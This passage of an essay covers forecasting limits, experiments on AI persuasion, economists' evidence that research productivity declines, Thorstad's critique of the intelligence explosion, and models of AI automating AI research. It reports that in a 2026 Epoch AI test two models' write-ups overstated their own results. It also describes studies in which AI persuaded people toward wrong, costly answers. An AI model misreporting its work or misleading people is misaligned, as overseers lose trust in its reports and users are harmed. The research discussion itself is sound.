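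Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Some of the changes may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the measurements. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The reduction in its errors peaked at 21 percent after four days. That suggests the changes partly corrected the measurements, but that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast.

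AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model without that growth could be predictable for a month even if the real atmosphere were not. Vonich and Hakim's result is therefore only weak evidence that the two-week limit is wrong, though it is still a good reason to look for better starting conditions.

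Even if there were a firm limit on predicting daily weather, other forecasts would still be possible. Alexander pointed out in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten that forecasters can predict the weather six days ahead much better than they could in 1990. They can also say something about the climate six months ahead, such as whether there will be a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Political forecasters may similarly be unable to predict the date of a riot but able to estimate the risk of unrest over a year.

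Meteorologists can measure how quickly errors grow by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, but nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI forecasts the effects of particular changes, because players can reload a saved game and change one thing. Researchers could also replay the same position many times to estimate the true probability of each outcome, which would let them separate a forecaster's mistakes from chance. However, the results would apply only to the game.

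### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score. Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or talk to a machine. There is no known maximum to compare the change in opinion with.

In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people took part in short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it had no clear advantage. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites this experiment as evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already proving wrong. But the human debaters were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and participants lost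 nothing by changing their minds.

Larger models do not seem to be much more persuasive when they can send only one message. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models with a tenth as many parameters. Most of the largest models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

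Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In another 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Among models the researchers had trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an additional shift in opinion of about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. If this pattern continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 points.

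The way developers trained and instructed the models mattered more than their size. Additional training for persuasion increased their persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. The small gain from larger models was therefore partly a limit of increasing size, which is only one way to make models more persuasive.

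Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. An AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect measured for political advertisements in earlier elections. This doesn't show that the AI was better than a skilled doorstep campaigner, who can answer a voter's objections, unlike an advertisement. Changing one's vote also isn't necessarily against one's self-interest.

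A quiz by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The 1,242 participants could earn more by answering correctly. Some discussed the questions with an AI and others with a person, who could earn bonuses for persuading them. Both the AI and the human persuaders argued for the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. Participants chose the answer the AI argued for about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the human persuaders. When the AI argued for wrong answers, participants answered fewer questions correctly and earned less.

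The AI therefore persuaded people to do something that cost them money, and did it better than human persuaders who had a reason to try. But those persuaders were not professionals, the sums were small, and the participants who followed bad advice presumably thought it would help them win. Misleading someone about a quiz question is easier than persuading them to hand over their savings or take part in a crime, where the harm is obvious and friends or relatives may object.

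*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots as further evidence. These deaths are a serious reason to worry about chatbots' effects on vulnerable people, but individual cases can't show how much the conversations contributed or whether a trained person could have had the same influence. A more direct test would compare how well AI and experienced salespeople or fundraisers persuade participants to make decisions they believe will cost them a meaningful amount of money. The researchers could return the money afterwards.

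## Whether research yields less as effort grows

Economists have tested a claim much like Chollet's, that science needs ever more resources to keep up a steady pace. They measure research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort in it. Their results matter for AI because developers increasingly use AI systems to build better ones. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, AI progress could slow even while the systems doing the research become more capable.

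### How economists measure research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and companies. They used the formula

research productivity = yearly growth rate / number of researchers.

Suppose 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year. If it later takes 800 researchers to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to an eighth of its earlier level.

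Research spending is easier to find in company accounts than the number of researchers, so an earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers it could have hired. The table shows some of the results. Where there are two figures, they come from different ways of counting the relevant research, such as by scientific publications or clinical trials.

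| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21 or never |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 |

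Chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. By this measure, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold.

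The decline is not universal. Research productivity rose for cotton on one measure, and it rose considerably for two categories of cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find at first. They also followed 469 companies for three decades. Judged by sales growth, about 12 percent became more productive at research, but on average the companies' research productivity fell by a factor of nine.

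### How progress can stay steady

Growth is research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. In the US economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers has to double just as often to keep growth constant.

A field's productivity can fall quickly either because each advance makes the next one much harder or because the field is advancing so fast. To separate these, Bloom and colleagues used a model in which research productivity is proportional to

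*A*^(−β),

where *A* is the level of technology and β is how strongly returns diminish. They estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore multiplies research productivity by

2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87,

a fall of only 13 percent. Each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity multiplies it by 2^(−3.4), or about 0.09. Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any field for which the researchers reported a positive β. Their research productivity fell quickly because density was growing by 35 percent a year, and demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for ever more research.

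The model also predicts what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose a field has 100 years of research behind it, all at the present level of effort. Doubling the technology again requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^β. That takes about 15 more years with the value of β for chips, and about 960 with the value for the economy. Technology could keep improving without limit in both cases, but most people would call the second one a plateau.

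*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”, in a nutshell* argues that growth depends on how fast the search for ideas becomes larger and more efficient, relative to how fast ideas get harder to find. Over most of history the search has grown faster than the difficulty, so progress has sped up. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, similarly advises people who want more innovation to think about population rather than reviving the culture of a golden age. AI could enlarge the population of researchers much faster than births can.

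### Criticisms of the measure

Measuring progress in percentages greatly affects estimates of research productivity. By that measure, going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is as much progress as going from one billion to two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, increasing more than two-million-fold. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added each year, research productivity would have risen more than 100,000-fold.

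Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Measuring progress as percentage growth is still sensible for studying the economy, because people usually care about the percentage by which their income rises. It is also the right measure for asking whether AI can keep improving exponentially. But it can't show that researchers have fewer or worse ideas than they used to.

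The measure also combines invention with adoption. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a company that develops better seeds, which farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or consider them risky. Crop yields then stagnate even though the research succeeded, and measured research productivity falls.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two by counting patents at US companies over 45 years. According to Asterisk, the average number of patents per unit of research spending has risen by about 50 percent since 1977, though it varies too much to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones, have tripled. But after accounting for growth in their patents, companies' average growth has declined.

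Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since their number also depends on what patent offices will grant and how eager companies are to file. The stock market value of the average patent has fallen too. Asterisk attributes this to markets rewarding innovative companies less than they used to, but a fall in the quality of inventions would have the same effect. Poor adoption can't easily explain the results for chips either, because the number of transistors on the best available chip doesn't depend on how many customers buy it. Doubling that number still takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did.

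### Why research became less productive

The most common explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A second is that researchers now have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. Institutions may also have become worse. Established companies may do more research to protect their market position than to create anything new, or governments may fund too little basic science.

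Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, suggest that the average researcher may also have become less able. The share of US workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, most of those who joined later would have been less able. Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. In the model they fitted to such data, researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

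Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold, or by three halvings, between the 1960s and the 2000s. The fall in researchers' ability could account for roughly one of those halvings. Ekerdt and Wu expect this effect to end when the share of workers in research stops rising, and they calculate that allowing for it nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that standard models predict. Their result depends on earnings being a good guide to research ability, which is doubtful for scientists who earn little from their discoveries.

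Not all of these causes would apply equally to AI researchers. If the easy discoveries have already been made, machines will also be left with the hard ones. But an AI system can read a field's literature in hours and pass what it learns to its copies, so the growing amount to learn should slow it much less than it slows people. The thousandth copy is also as able as the first. And a company that finds a better way to train AI can use it the same week, without having to persuade anyone else to adopt it. Historical declines in research productivity therefore probably overstate how fast returns would diminish for machines, although nobody knows by how much.

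### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that diminishing returns are a serious problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level. He doubts that machines which improve themselves would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons:

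- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs much stronger evidence than a claim about ordinary growth.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first.
- One component that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
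- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

To support his second reason, Thorstad cites Bloom's figures for chips and a similar decline in medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so replacing people with machines would not remove it.

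For the fifth, he points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

Thorstad then examines two well-known arguments for an explosion. The first comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person, helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from a field's first years, when easy discoveries were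 still available, can't show that such returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

Nick Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He wrote the speed of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort put into improving the system and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. In one scenario, effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Growth is then proportional to *I*^2. Bostrom calculated that intelligence would double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 and approach infinity at 18.

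Bostrom cited Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls, assuming that roughly constant effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because each doubling of chip density came to require 18 times as many researchers. He is right that this undermines Bostrom's evidence. He also warns against assuming that accelerating trends will continue. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that one model predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations later projected that it would level off at about 11 billion.

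### Replies to Thorstad

Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration. Research slows down if effort stays the same, but in a self-improving system each advance also adds to the effort, and progress accelerates if effort grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example of chips, ideas became harder to find so slowly (β = 0.2) that progress would have accelerated strongly if each doubling in chip density had also doubled the number of researchers. But better chips did not produce engineers, and factories take years to build.

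Copying also weakens the argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if no researcher becomes smarter. Its research effort still doubles, or nearly doubles if the extra researchers don't interfere with one another.

Thorstad's evidence on performance also depends on the scale used. As Ord argued, a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, though longer tasks may not be proportionately harder.

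Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's scenario of near-infinite growth in 18 months holds up against all these replies. It is much weaker against the expectation that AI will far exceed people over a decade or two. He does not claim that this is physically impossible, and he describes diminishing returns as less of a threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

### A model of AI that improves AI

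Researchers at Forethought and Epoch AI have tried to make the question precise for improvements in software alone, with the number of chips held fixed. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient.

To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Suppose AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to software efficiency. After each doubling, the next one needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research, but the researchers work twice as fast. It therefore takes

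2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If *r* is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 11,600 years | 17,900 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
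| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 4 days | 2.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Returns to research can diminish in every row, meaning that each percentage gain takes more work than the last, yet the outcomes range from near-stagnation to explosive growth. For comparison, *r* equals 1/β in Bloom's model, so it was about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy.

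Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. It got about 1.4 for computer vision, where researchers have good records of how much compute a program needs to recognise images with a given accuracy, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. It concluded that the data were too limited to show whether *r* is generally above 1.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it. They raised it because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. They lowered it because past researchers also had increasing compute for experiments, which would not grow if the number of chips stayed fixed. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This range covers every row of the table, so the evidence falls well short of showing whether diminishing returns will prevent an intelligence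 explosion.

The model also assumes that AI's thinking is the only input that matters. If researchers have to wait for training runs to finish, doubling their effort may not double the pace of research. And *r* cannot stay constant for ever, because there must be a most efficient way to do any given job. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall below 1 and eventually towards zero, so even an explosion would level off.

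### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimated that when AI first takes over all AI research, software could still become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient (20 to 53 doublings) before it nears its limits. Better algorithms currently multiply effective compute by about three each year. At that rate, software would near its limits in about 13 years at the low end and 34 at the high end.

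They based their estimate partly on the human brain. A person learns to speak, drive and do research with far less computation than developers use to train a leading model, so software at least that efficient should be possible. They then allowed for improvements that evolution never found. The comparison may overstate the possible gains, because evolution had done some of the work before the person was born. The rest of the estimate is mostly judgement, and its range of ten orders of magnitude reflects that.

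Some parts of AI software have less room to improve. OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 puts a firm limit on one of the operations that neural networks use most. But a network that needs fewer multiplications to learn the same thing would get around it. Even the low estimate leaves much more room than there would be if progress were to level off just above today's systems.

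Davidson and Houlden combined these guesses in a simulation. They estimated that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance that better software would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

### How much research AI did in 2026

AI did only part of AI research in 2026. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

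A share like this has a limited effect on speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. This calculation leaves out any help that AI gives people with the other 74 percent. It is consistent with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. For self-improvement to work as in Forethought's model, the share would have to come close to 100 percent.

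The remaining parts of the work may be the hardest to automate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's model carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Following a known procedure with little help is evidently much easier than finding a better one.

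Epoch AI tested the second ability in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent one.

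One method is a small sample, and most human attempts to invent something on demand also fail. The machine proofs of 2026 show that AI can find new ideas when a program can check each step. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, but models have improved at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic ran the test on its own model, and the test covered single steps, not whole research programmes. Still, the figures show no sign of a plateau in research judgement.

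### More researchers or smarter ones

Forethought's model treats research effort as one quantity, whether it comes from more researchers or better ones. Bloom's measure does the same, because it divides spending by a standard wage and so counts a scientist who earns twice that wage as two researchers. Such data cannot show whether one brilliant scientist achieves as much as two ordinary ones or a thousand.

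Additional researchers bring diminishing returns of their own, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues checked their results under the assumption that research input grows as the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75. A thousand researchers would then do the work of

1,000^0.75 ≈ 178

who never overlapped. With this allowance, research productivity for chips falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8, so crowding could explain part of the decline but not most of it.

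Copies of one AI might duplicate more work than people do, because they think alike. Suppose that doubling the copies helped only as much as multiplying a field's human researchers by 2^0.75, or 1.68. At Forethought's central value of 1.2 for *r*, each doubling in efficiency would then take 6 percent longer than the last, instead of 11 percent less time, so a modest loss from duplicated work could turn acceleration into a slowdown. But copies could also divide the work better than people do, since they can share complete records of what they have tried.

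Smarter researchers can solve some problems that no number of less capable ones could. Suppose a problem takes one insight, and each researcher independently has a one in 1,000 chance of having it. A thousand researchers then have a 63 percent chance of solving the problem, and doubling either their number or each one's chance raises this to about 86 percent, so more researchers and smarter ones help equally. But if the solution requires one mind to hold more ideas at once than any of the researchers can, each one's chance is zero, and adding more researchers of the same ability does not help.

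The share of research problems of this second kind is unknown. If it is small, large numbers of human-level AI systems could do most of what a superintelligence could. If it is large, progress might slow as the problems solvable with more systems run out, then speed up again when a more capable model arrives. Epoch AI's test is a small piece of evidence that large numbers of systems are not always enough, because thousands of dollars of experiments did not make up for the idea the models were missing.
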